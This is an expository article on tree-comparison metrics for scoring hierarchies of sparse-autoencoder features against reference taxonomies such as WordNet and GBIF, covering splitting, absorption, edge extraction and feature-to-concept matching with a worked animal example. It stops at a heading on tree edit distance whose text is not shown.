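# Tree-comparison metrics for scoring learned feature hierarchies against reference taxonomies

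## Learned feature hierarchies and reference taxonomies

A tree-comparison metric measures how closely one hierarchy resembles another. Biologists use such metrics to compare rival evolutionary trees, and computer scientists use them to compare documents, programs and clusterings. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use them to compare concepts that software has extracted from a network and arranged from general to specific with a classification that people made, such as the lexical database WordNet or a tree of species. A close match would be some evidence that the network's internal concepts correspond to human ones. But the score depends a good deal on the metric, because the two hierarchies rarely contain the same concepts or have the same shape.

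### Sparse autoencoders and their features

When a neural network processes a word or a patch of an image, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector. Single entries in that vector seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network trained to rebuild the vector from a few active features chosen out of a large learned set. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, write it in two lines:

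$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,f(x)+b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f(x)$ holds one non-negative number per feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Feature $i$ is active, or "fires", when $f_i(x)>0$. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is feature $i$'s direction in activation space, and the SAE reconstructs $x$ by adding up the directions of the active features, each weighted by $f_i(x)$. Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping few features active, either with a penalty or with a hard limit (a "TopK" SAE keeps the K strongest features and zeroes the rest).

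An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned, and dictionaries are large. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 24,576 features on a single layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and let roughly 32 to 80 of them fire on each token (a word or piece of a word).

Training doesn't label these features, so researchers look at the inputs on which a feature fires most strongly and guess what they have in common. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used one language model to guess the labels and a second to predict, from the label alone, whether the feature would fire on unseen paper abstracts. Median correlations between predicted and actual firing were 0.65 to 0.71 for machine-learning papers and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy papers. A name like "the dog feature" therefore means only that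 the feature fires mostly on dogs in the inputs people have checked.

An ordinary dictionary is also a flat list of features with no edges between them. A feature hierarchy is a graph over that list, with edges running from more general features to more specific ones. Something beyond the basic SAE has to supply these edges.

### What splitting and absorption do to a hierarchy

Training for sparsity can distort a dictionary's features for general concepts. Suppose the activation vector for a dog is the sum of two directions, $v_{animal}+v_{dog}$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two active features to reconstruct it. A dictionary whose "dog" feature points along the sum needs only one, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training that favours few active features therefore favours the second dictionary, even though its "animal" feature does not fire on dogs.

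Feature splitting is a well-known distortion in which several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature from a smaller one. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a "punctuation mark" feature that splits into features for periods, commas and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. They also cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. In a hierarchy, splitting means that the inner node that should be the parent of the narrow features is missing.

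In feature absorption, a general feature survives but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues traced an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate Lily feature covered that case. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, calls the result "animal-except-dog". The animal and dog nodes both still exist, but the edge between them is harder to detect, because the usual sign that dog belongs under animal is that the animal feature fires whenever the dog feature does. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, also describe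 a softer form, in which the parent still fires, but more weakly as the child grows stronger.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are the best-known attempt at a remedy. Bussmann and colleagues train nested dictionaries of increasing size at once, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{(m)}\rVert^2$$

plus an auxiliary term, where $\hat{x}_{(m)}$ uses only the first $m$ features. The earliest features have to rebuild the input with no help from later ones, so it pays for them to stay general. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary. On synthetic data with a known tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that parents in a standard SAE went silent when their children fired, while the Matryoshka SAE kept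 them active.

It is unclear how far such toy results generalize. Plascencia built a synthetic dictionary of 256 features in 64 dimensions, tied varying shares of them into parent-child pairs, and trained 200 plain SAEs on the data. None recovered the whole dictionary. None merged a parent with its child either, although theory predicts that the best possible solution does so in the two-feature case. Reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the learned directions were mostly some way from the true ones. The test was strict (a cosine similarity of 0.95 for every feature) and the architecture was old, so this is weak evidence about newer variants. But it does show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features capture a hierarchy present in the data.

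### Hierarchies built into training

Matryoshka training encourages general and specific features without recording which belongs under which. Several newer architectures record it.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents the Hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, which has exactly two levels. Each feature in the top-level SAE has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sub-features, which runs only when the parent feature fires. A "corgi" feature under "dog" therefore cannot fire on an input where "dog" does not. In one learned example, a "marriage" feature has sub-features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The small SAE keeps only its strongest sub-feature on each input, so sub-features of the same parent never fire together. This suits dog breeds better than it suits overlapping refinements, such as a dog that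 is both asleep and on a leash.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, use the similar name HSAE for a different design. They train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Every 5,000 training steps, each feature is assigned the most similar feature one level up as its parent. An extra loss pulls each parent's output towards the sum of its children's outputs. Without that loss, the mismatch between when parents fired and when any of their children fired rose from 21.3 to 29.7. The 20% of candidate features least similar to their best available parent are left out of the hierarchy. Nothing gates the children, so a child can fire while its parent is silent.

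Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE does have a gate. It arranges features in two or four layers and gives each feature one parent in any earlier layer, or else an imaginary root. The final activation of feature $i$ is

$$f_i^*(x)=f_i(x)\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[f^*_{parent(i)}(x)>0\right]$$

which is zero whenever the parent is inactive (features under the root are exempt). Every so often during training, features that have gone dead move to parents with more reconstruction error left to explain. Because a parent can sit several layers up, branches may differ in depth.

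All three designs allow a feature at most one parent, so they output a tree or a collection of trees regardless of what the network represents. A concept that belongs in two places can be put in only one of them.

A newer design, from *TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses a human taxonomy during training. It stacks one SAE per level of the taxonomy and trains each concept's slot to be active whenever one of its subtypes is. The paper's animal taxonomy has 18 terminal concepts, 6 intermediate ones and 2 at the top. Scoring such a model against the taxonomy it was trained on would measure how well the training worked, not whether a network arrives at human categories on its own.

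### Hierarchies inferred from activations

The alternative is to train an SAE with no explicit edges and look for them afterwards. The standard test asks how often a candidate parent $p$ is active when a candidate child $c$ is active:

$$P(p\mid c)=\frac{\sum_x \mathbf{1}[f_p(x)>0 \text{ and } f_c(x)>0]}{\sum_x \mathbf{1}[f_c(x)>0]}$$

The procedure draws an edge from $p$ to $c$ if the value exceeds a threshold $\tau$, a condition Cao and colleagues call activation coverage. The rationale is that every dog is an animal, so an animal feature should fire wherever a dog feature does, but the reverse need not hold.

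Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, weight each case by how strongly the child fires:

$$C_{pc}=\frac{\sum_{x:\,p,c\text{ active}} f_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\,c\text{ active}} f_c(x)}$$

Weighting by activation strength can change whether an edge exists. Suppose a dog feature fires on four inputs with strengths 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the animal feature is active on all but the last. The unweighted share of the dog feature's inputs on which the animal feature is also active is 3/4, or 0.75. Weighted by the dog feature's strength, the share is 15/16, or about 0.94. At a threshold of 0.9, only the weighted version puts dog under animal.

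Thresholding alone leaves a messy graph, and the pruning rules matter as much as the formula. Grandien and colleagues apply the weighted version to images with $\tau=0.9$. They first discard features that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples. They then drop roots with fewer than five descendants, nodes that no surviving root reaches, and nodes whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary. Finally, they apply a transitive reduction, which deletes an edge from animal to dog if a longer path, say through carnivore, already connects them. The result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a hierarchy in which a node may have more than one parent.

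O'Neill and colleagues had earlier built something closer to a tree. They kept the strongest co-firing links that form no loop and pointed each link from the more frequently active feature to the rarer one. This direction rule prevents two features that nearly always fire together, and so pass the threshold in both directions, from becoming each other's parent. The result is not quite a tree in the usual sense, because a feature linked to two more frequent ones still has two parents.

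### Why firing together is not enough

Cao and colleagues argue that activation coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation.

A "PCA feature" is a feature whose direction lies close to the main axis of variation of the activation space. One such feature fires on about 20% of test tokens and has no meaning that researchers could identify. Yet most of the more selective, interpretable features score perfect coverage with it as their parent, because it fires whenever they do. Its frequency alone doesn't explain this, since it would cover only about 20% of each child's firings if the features fired independently. The extracted graph therefore groups many unrelated features under a parent with no identified meaning.

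In the other example, the parent is meaningful. Feature 1343 in a two-layer Tree SAE fires mainly on expressions of time such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. The coverage test gives it two sensible children, but also feature 15275, which fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is barely active on those words, but the test treats a faint activation like a strong one. Wittenmayer and colleagues' weighting would not fix this by itself, because it uses the strength of the child, not the parent. Their requirement that a concept pass a minimum level before it counts as active could help.

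Cao and colleagues' own fix is a second condition. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect when the child is active, and take the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. The reconstruction score is then

$$S_{res}(p,c)=\min\left(d_c^*\cdot d_c,\; d_c^*\cdot d_p\right)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions of the child and the parent. Both features have to point towards the child's concept for the score to be high. The political feature fails, and so do the ten children of the PCA feature that they tested. The new condition is not enough alone either. By probe direction, a feature for numerical prefixes ("Mon", "Poly") looks like a better parent for the Monday feature than the time feature does, and coverage is needed to throw it out.

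Coverage is still useful evidence, but it is not enough on its own. Cao and colleagues found that in standard SAEs, candidate pairs with higher coverage also tended to have better-aligned directions. They also report that Tree SAE's own structure still contains pairs that break the reconstruction condition.

Even a pair that passes both tests may not be one a taxonomist would recognise. Wittenmayer and colleagues deliberately count parts as children, so "turtle shell" can sit under "turtle" beside "leatherback turtle". Grandien and colleagues found a bird feature with angels below it, presumably because of the wings, and a "pool" feature that covers both swimming pools and billiards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that in one group of 916 edges between language-model features, 99.6% were "predictive", meaning that one feature indicated the context in which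 another would fire, and almost none were taxonomic. To count as taxonomic, two features had to share at least half of their top eight tokens, which seems too strict for broad parents, since the top eight tokens of a good animal feature might include no dogs. Still, non-taxonomic edges are common enough that a low score against a taxonomy can mean the graph records some other relation.

### Reference taxonomies

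WordNet, a human-made reference taxonomy, groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the noun sets by "is a kind of". These links form a DAG, so a set can have more than one parent. Dog, for example, has two direct parents, canine and domestic animal. The path from dog up to the root, "entity", takes thirteen steps through canine and eight through domestic animal, so dog has no single depth. WordNet stores part-whole links separately, so a reference made only of its "is a kind of" links does not put turtle shell under turtle.

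ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes its classes from WordNet. The widely used ImageNet-1k version has 1,000 classes, none of which is an ancestor of another, and WordNet supplies the hierarchy above them. This hierarchy is a DAG if all of WordNet's links are kept and a tree if only one path per class is kept, so reports of scores against "the ImageNet hierarchy" need to specify which was used. Grandien and colleagues used this hierarchy to check their structural measures, although the measures don't need a reference taxonomy.

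Species taxonomies are simpler in this respect. iNaturalist, where volunteers post wildlife sightings, and the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which pools species records from museums and many other sources, both maintain classifications that are trees, because each accepted group has one parent. A species belongs to one genus, and a genus to one family. Outdated names are listed as synonyms of accepted ones and don't add a second parent. However, a species tree groups organisms only by biological classification, so it has no nodes for "pet", "farm animal" or "things that live in water", even though these may be natural concepts.

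Narrower fields have references of their own. O'Neill and colleagues suggest the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus as a yardstick for features learned from astronomy papers.

### A worked example

A small example makes the difficulties easier to see. The reference tree R has ten nodes:

```
animal
├── bird
│   ├── robin
│   ├── owl
│   └── duck
└── mammal
    ├── carnivore
    │   ├── dog
    │   └── cat
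    └── whale
```

"Carnivore" here means the biological order Carnivora. Owls eat meat too, but they are not in it.

We score three hypothetical dictionaries against R and compare the results. Each has faults or additions of a kind that real SAEs could produce.

- **Dictionary A** has "animal" directly above the six leaves robin, owl, duck, dog, cat and whale. It has no features for bird, mammal or carnivore, as might happen if splitting had removed the middle of the hierarchy.
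- **Dictionary B** is R with one change: duck sits under mammal instead of bird.
- **Dictionary C** contains all of R and adds three features. "Pet" sits under animal and above dog and cat, which keep carnivore as a parent too. "Leashed dog" and "sleeping dog" sit under dog.

| Hierarchy | Nodes | Edges | Leaves | Greatest depth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | tree |
| A | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | tree |
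| B | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | tree |
| C | 13 | 14 | 7 | 4 | DAG |

Depth is the number of steps down from "animal" along the longest path. For now, we assume that each feature's label is right and that each feature corresponds to the concept with the same name.

B shows that a small change can move a node. Suppose the duck feature fires on 1,000 inputs, and that the bird feature is active on 850 of those and the mammal feature on 910, perhaps because ducks turn up in text about farms. At a threshold of 0.9, duck's only parent is mammal. Just below 0.85 it has both parents, and at 0.95 it has neither. C could come only from a graph inferred this way, because H-SAE, HSAE and Tree SAE cannot give dog two parents.

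B also raises the problem of partial matches. Its "mammal" feature covers whale, dog, cat and duck, while the reference concept covers only whale, dog and cat, so the two share three of four leaves. One could score this as an imperfect match or as no match. An "animal-except-dog" feature poses the same choice.

Unmatched nodes include both features with no reference concept and reference concepts with no feature. A lacks three concepts that R contains. C has three features that R lacks, but none is obviously a mistake. Dogs on leashes are a reasonable subcategory of dogs, and "pet" is close to WordNet's "domestic animal". A metric that penalizes every extra node still counts all three features as errors.

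The difference in depth is clearest in A, where dog is one step below animal, compared with three in R. None of A's six edges is in R, but all six are true, because a robin is an animal even if other categories come between them. This mismatch is common in real dictionaries. An H-SAE has two levels by design, and most of the other SAE types that Grandien and colleagues compared also gave shallow graphs, while WordNet puts dog up to thirteen steps below its root.

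Multiple parents cause a problem only in C, but it is a more basic problem. Many tree metrics assume a single path from the root to each node, while C has two paths to dog, one of length three through mammal and carnivore and another of length two through pet. Dog and cat also have two closest shared ancestors, neither of which is above the other. Pet and carnivore are above the same leaves (cat, leashed dog and sleeping dog), so a metric that identifies a node by the leaves below it cannot distinguish them.

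## Matching features to concepts before comparing trees

The worked example assumed that each feature corresponds to the concept with the same name. Features in real dictionaries have numbers instead of names, and the numbers are arbitrary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that two training runs might produce the same dictionary with its features in a different order.

Most tree-comparison metrics need the two trees to share labels. Tree edit distance, in its usual form, depends on whether two nodes have the same label, and Robinson–Foulds distance depends on whether both trees group the same named leaves together. A metric that used only shape would need no labels, but it would give a perfect score to a hierarchy of unrelated concepts if it branched the same way as the reference taxonomy.

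Researchers therefore first need a matching, which assigns learned features to reference concepts. Errors in the matching affect every later score and are easy to confuse with errors in the hierarchy. In dictionary B, for example, duck sits under mammal. If the feature labeled "duck" actually fires on the duck-billed platypus, only the label is wrong, but a tree metric would still penalize B for the edge.

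### Scoring a feature on labelled inputs

The most direct method uses inputs that people have already labelled. It treats the feature as a yes-or-no detector, positive when the activation reaches a threshold $\tau$, and compares it with the labels for one concept. Let TP be the number of inputs where the feature fires and the concept is present, FP the number where it fires without the concept, and FN the number where the concept is present and the feature stays silent. Then

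$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall both are.

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs: 100 of dogs, 50 of wolves and 850 of other things. A "dog" feature fires on 80 of the dogs, 20 of the wolves and nothing else. Its precision and recall are both 80/100, so its F1 for dog is 0.80.

Whether this is a match depends on the F1 cutoff. At 0.75 the feature matches, and the hierarchy has a dog node. At 0.85 it doesn't match, and a metric that penalizes unmatched nodes on both sides counts two errors, a missing concept and an extra feature. The activation threshold $\tau$ matters too. If the feature responds only weakly to most wolves, a higher $\tau$ might leave it firing on 78 dogs and 4 wolves, which would raise its F1 to 0.86 and make it a match even at the 0.85 cutoff.

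The same feature could also match a different concept. If the reference taxonomy has a node "canine" above dog and wolf, the feature's F1 for canine is also 0.80, because all 100 of its firings are correct and it misses 50 of the 150 canines. If it fired on one more wolf photograph, its F1 would be 0.805 for canine and 0.796 for dog, and its best match would move up a level in the tree.

F1 also depends on the mix of inputs. If the collection held 500 wolves and the feature still fired on 40% of them, its F1 for dog would drop to 0.42, even though the feature was the same. So F1 scores from different test collections are not directly comparable.

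Instead of applying a cutoff, one can keep the partial match as a number. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) does this for pairs of features from two SAEs by spreading each feature's activation energy over its counterparts in the other dictionary. In one pair, both features had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. The match accounted for 98.75% of one feature's energy but only 54.76% of the other's, which suggests that one of them is broader. Some tree metrics can use these fractions, for instance to set the penalty for changing one label into another, but a plain count of shared nodes cannot.

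### Comparing directions and names

One can also score a feature against a concept by the cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and a direction that represents the concept, rather than by when the feature fires. The score is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The true directions are known only in synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features, 10,880 of them arranged in 128 trees. It pairs learned and true features by cosine similarity and also measures how well each learned feature detects its closest true one. The best architecture, a Matryoshka SAE, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974. So partial matches are normal even on data designed to suit SAEs.

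For a real network, researchers have to estimate the concept's direction, for instance with a linear probe like the one Cao and colleagues use to check edges. Hierarchies add a further difficulty. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use an identity that holds whenever a child $c$ is active only if its parent $p$ is:

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p+\lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c-\lambda a_p),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

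Here $z$ is how strongly each feature is active and $a$ is its direction. Both sides produce the same activation vector, and their features fire on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs. If $a_p$ and $a_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the child on the right has a cosine similarity to $a_c$ of 0.71 when $\lambda=1$ and 0.45 when $\lambda=2$. A dictionary could therefore get every firing pattern right and still fail a test that compares directions. Where labelled inputs exist, using them to match a hierarchy seems safer than comparing directions.

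A third option is to match features to taxonomy nodes by name. A language model can guess a label for each feature after training, as in O'Neill and colleagues' work, and software can then look up that label in the taxonomy. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds naming into training. It pulls each decoder direction towards the nearest token embedding, the vector that represents a token at the language model's input, and names the feature after that token. In GPT-2 small, about 90% of features in layers 0 to 10 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their token's embedding after training. But tokens don't always correspond to single taxonomy nodes. The token "seal" could mean the animal or the stamp, and a technical term such as "Carnivora" may have no token of its own.

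A feature's name is a guess about what the feature detects, however the name was produced. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats descriptions as hypotheses to test on unseen positive examples and hard negatives, which are similar inputs that lack the concept, such as wolves and foxes for a dog feature. The survey also warns that one description may fit several unrelated features. A name alone is therefore weaker evidence of a match than a good F1 score, but it is still useful for proposing candidates and may be the only evidence available when no inputs are labelled.

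### One feature per concept, or several

Matching each concept to its best-scoring feature can assign the same feature to two concepts. This is awkward in a hierarchy because if dog and canine share a feature, the edge from canine to dog runs from that feature to itself.

A one-to-one assignment rules this out. It chooses a set of pairs $M$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in M} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of feature $i$ for concept $j$, and each feature and each concept appears in at most one pair. Mathematicians call this an optimal bipartite matching, and the Hungarian algorithm finds it exactly. To continue the example, suppose a second feature fires on 54 dogs and nothing else:

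| | F1 for dog | F1 for canine |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (80 dogs, 20 wolves) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Feature 2 (54 dogs) | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Matching feature 1 to canine and feature 2 to dog gives the best total, 1.50. The reverse gives 1.33. Dog is matched to its second-best feature because that leaves a better one for canine.

The algorithm may pair a concept with something even when the concept has no real counterpart. *Automated Cross-database Mapping of Atomic Energy-Level Data for Astrophysical Plasma Models* (2026) describes this problem in aligning two physics databases. The paper subtracts a threshold from every score before maximizing the total, so that a pair scoring below the threshold lowers the total and is left out. In one example, this method keeps a single strong pair over two pairs that barely pass the threshold, with scores of 0.72 and 0.78.

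It isn't clear how often the matching rule changes the outcome. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared two SAEs, letting several features share a partner gave almost the same set of matched features as the Hungarian algorithm (overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1). But a taxonomy contains many nested concepts that overlap by definition, such as dog and canine, so conflicts over the same match may be more common.

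One-to-one matching also handles splitting badly, because several narrow features may together cover a concept that none of them covers alone. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches each concept to a small coalition of features, which counts as active if any member fires. The procedure first picks the feature that best fits the concept's labelled images. It then sets aside the images this feature covers, picks the feature that best fits the rest, and repeats until the coalition's F1 stops improving. On photographs of birds and of everyday scenes, coalitions of up to three features consistently outperformed single features. With a limit of 20 features per coalition, half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five.

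*ESSI* (2026) picks the smallest group of features whose classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy of one trained on every feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) requires all features in a group to fire at once, which removes false positives. Combining five features raised F1 for the tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768 in one type of SAE. But for 12 of 15 concepts, the best score across both SAE types tested came from a single feature in a TopK SAE, so groups are not always needed.

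Matching a coalition of features to one concept can hide faults that a tree metric should detect. Dictionary A has no bird feature. If the test images contain equal numbers of robins, owls and ducks, each of A's three bird-species features has an F1 of only 0.5 for bird, but together they reach 1.0. Other coalitions match mammal and carnivore, which A also lacks. A many-to-one matching would therefore report all ten concepts of R in a dictionary with seven features, although the three missing concepts have no nodes in A's graph and so no edges to score.

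### Picking the best of 100,000 features

Choosing the best feature for each concept creates a selection bias that grows with the size of the dictionary. Suppose a concept has only 20 labelled inputs, ten positive and ten negative, and every feature fires at random on half of all inputs. The chance that a given feature agrees with at least 18 of the 20 labels is about 1 in 5,000. We would expect 0.1 such matches among 500 features and about 20 among 100,000. The selected feature would appear to match the concept well, but on 20 new inputs it would agree with only about ten labels. Trying many activation thresholds for each feature increases the bias further.

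The standard protection against spurious matches is to choose the feature and threshold on one part of the labelled data and report F1 on another. This removes matches that hold only on the data used to choose them, but some spurious matches survive. Even in an untrained SAE, a few of the random directions will happen to separate birds from vehicles, because the inputs are far from random. These directions will also separate birds from vehicles in new photographs, and a larger dictionary contains more of them.

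Klotz and colleagues found that the matching scores of untrained SAEs rise with dictionary size, so they subtract the untrained score from the trained one. After this correction, larger dictionaries did not always score higher. They tested sizes from 128 to 4,096 features, and on the bird photographs, Matryoshka SAEs peaked at 256 and TopK SAEs at 2,048. On the everyday scenes, scores mostly held steady or kept improving with size.

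A feature may correlate with a concept but respond to something else. A water feature, for example, could pass as a duck feature if most ducks in the photographs are swimming. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to change one attribute at a time, such as a bird's belly pattern, and checked whether the matched features responded. For TopK SAEs on birds, matching scores rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, but responsiveness peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the better matches in the larger dictionaries were evidently tracking something else in the picture.

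### Three known hierarchies at nine dictionary sizes

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether SAEs recover the concepts in a known hierarchy. They theorize that a network builds its representations from a fixed stock of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. This theory predicts that a large enough dictionary contains both parents and children, so a general feature lost to splitting should return as the dictionary grows.

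They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so these SAEs had one input per text instead of one per token. The dictionaries had nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 features. Three hierarchies served as references:

| Hierarchy | Labelled inputs | Categories |
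|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 200,000 common English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter beginnings |
| Cities | 69,182 cities, each in two questions | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| GBIF species | 382,781 names for 123,495 species | 499 groups at six ranks, from kingdom to genus |

Every category had at least 100 positive examples. The cities were embedded as questions of the form "what continent is [city] in". No dictionary could reliably detect the continent from the bare city names.

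They split each collection in half. On one half, they tried every activation value of every feature as a threshold and kept the feature and threshold with the highest F1 for each category. They then scored that choice on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest with either 65,536 or 131,072 features, the two largest sizes. As size increased, there were also more parent-child pairs in which both concepts scored above 0.6 and each had a different feature.

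The letter "a" shows how a parent can disappear and return. The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which the best "a" feature in the Gemini dictionaries fired:

| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the 2,048-feature dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general feature on most of those words. The 131,072-feature dictionary contained both the general feature and the specific ones. Several other letters followed the same pattern.

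But the limit on active features changed along with dictionary size. The four smallest SAEs could keep 32 features active per input, while the two largest could keep 128. When Peng and colleagues retrained smaller dictionaries with 128 active features, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active features. A missing inner node, like those in dictionary A, may therefore reflect this training setting more than anything about the network, so a fair comparison of dictionaries should hold the setting fixed.

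The held-out half and the 100-example minimum help guard against lucky matches. However, the F1 scores don't subtract the score of an untrained SAE, so the larger pool of candidates may explain part of the general rise, though it can't explain why the score for the letter "a" fell as the pool grew. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to the internal layers of language models, where most SAE research takes place.

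### Scoring whole WordNet families

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, score whole families of concepts instead of single ones. A family is a WordNet noun with several of its subtypes, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear. For a family $F$ with $K_F$ children they compute

$$\text{gap}(F)=s_{parent}(F)-\frac{1}{K_F}\sum_{j=1}^{K_F}s_{child,j}(F)$$

Each $s$ measures how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a direction estimated from the model's activations on the family's words. A large gap means the dictionary captures what the family has in common better than it captures the individual members.

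The gap tests a theory of when one shared feature is cheaper than several specific ones. Suppose $k$ children are active at once, each the sum of a shared direction and a private one of size $\alpha$, and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Using one feature per child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using only the shared feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2k$. The shared feature is the cheaper choice when

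$$\lambda\ge\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2=0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. Families with a higher threshold should be less likely to collapse into one feature, so the theory predicts a negative correlation between threshold and gap. Zhang and colleagues call this collapse absorption, but here the parent replaces its children instead of failing to activate on them.

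They tested this on Pythia-160m, a small language model. On the 50 families used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. They then froze every choice before testing new families, of which 75 passed the filters at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11. The correlations were similar, at −0.605 and −0.914. None of 500 random regroupings, with children borrowed from other families, gave a result as strong.

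The frozen holdout matters because an earlier test had failed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a simpler measure, the share of a family's words on which the same feature fires most strongly. They set −0.6 as the passing mark and got +0.41. They traced much of that result to family size, since in a family of $K$ words any one feature fires most strongly on $1/K$ of them by chance. They developed the gap measure afterwards, and testing it on unseen families makes it much less likely that it merely fits the old data. However, each layer needed its own way of estimating the family's direction, and the layer-6 method did no better than random regroupings on the layer-11 holdout. The evidence comes from one small model, and the random groups were not matched for word frequency or for similarity between the words.

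For tree comparison, the main limitation is that all the parent-child relations come from WordNet. The result suggests that the dictionary's directions reflect real families, but the score uses no learned edges. It is also unclear whether parent and child are separate nodes, because the parent category gained the same median amount whether the researchers pushed the model's activations along a family's parent direction or along a child direction.

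### When every concept is found but the edges are wrong

A good feature hierarchy must recover the nodes, but recovering them doesn't guarantee that it recovers the edges. For example, if the test set has 1,000 inputs for each of R's six leaves, an "animal-except-dog" feature fires on 5,000 of the 6,000 animals and on nothing else, so its F1 for animal is 0.91. A perfect dog feature scores 1.0 for dog. Both pass any reasonable cutoff, so both concepts count as recovered. But the animal-except-dog feature never fires on a dog, so its activation coverage of the dog feature is zero and the edge from animal to dog is missing.

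Dictionary B has the opposite problem, an extra edge in the wrong place. With the duck counts from the worked example (850 for bird, 910 for mammal) and no other mistakes, the two features have F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.87. At a cutoff of 0.6, B and C each have all ten of R's concepts, while A has seven. Node-level recovery therefore ranks A last and gives B and C the same score, even though B puts ducks among the mammals.

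Peng and colleagues also extracted edges in a separate analysis. In the Gemini dictionary with 131,072 features, they applied a coverage threshold of 0.70 to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, to guard against small samples. They also required the child to be active in at most half of the parent's cases. Removing shortcuts left 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from food through potatoes to hash browns. They illustrate the graph with hand-picked branches for food and music but do not score it against GBIF or another taxonomy, so the node scores and the edges remain separate results about the same dictionary.

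Joining them would require deciding how to treat unmatched nodes. GBIF supplies 499 categories in this experiment, so a one-to-one matching would leave more than 99.6% of the 131,072 features without a concept. A metric that counts each unmatched feature as an error would give almost any large dictionary a very poor score. The alternative is to delete unmatched features before the comparison and reconnect their matched ancestors and descendants. In dictionary C, this removes "pet", "leashed dog" and "sleeping dog". A transitive reduction then deletes the reconnected edges from animal to dog and cat. C is now identical to R and gets a perfect score from any of the metrics.

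## Tree edit distance

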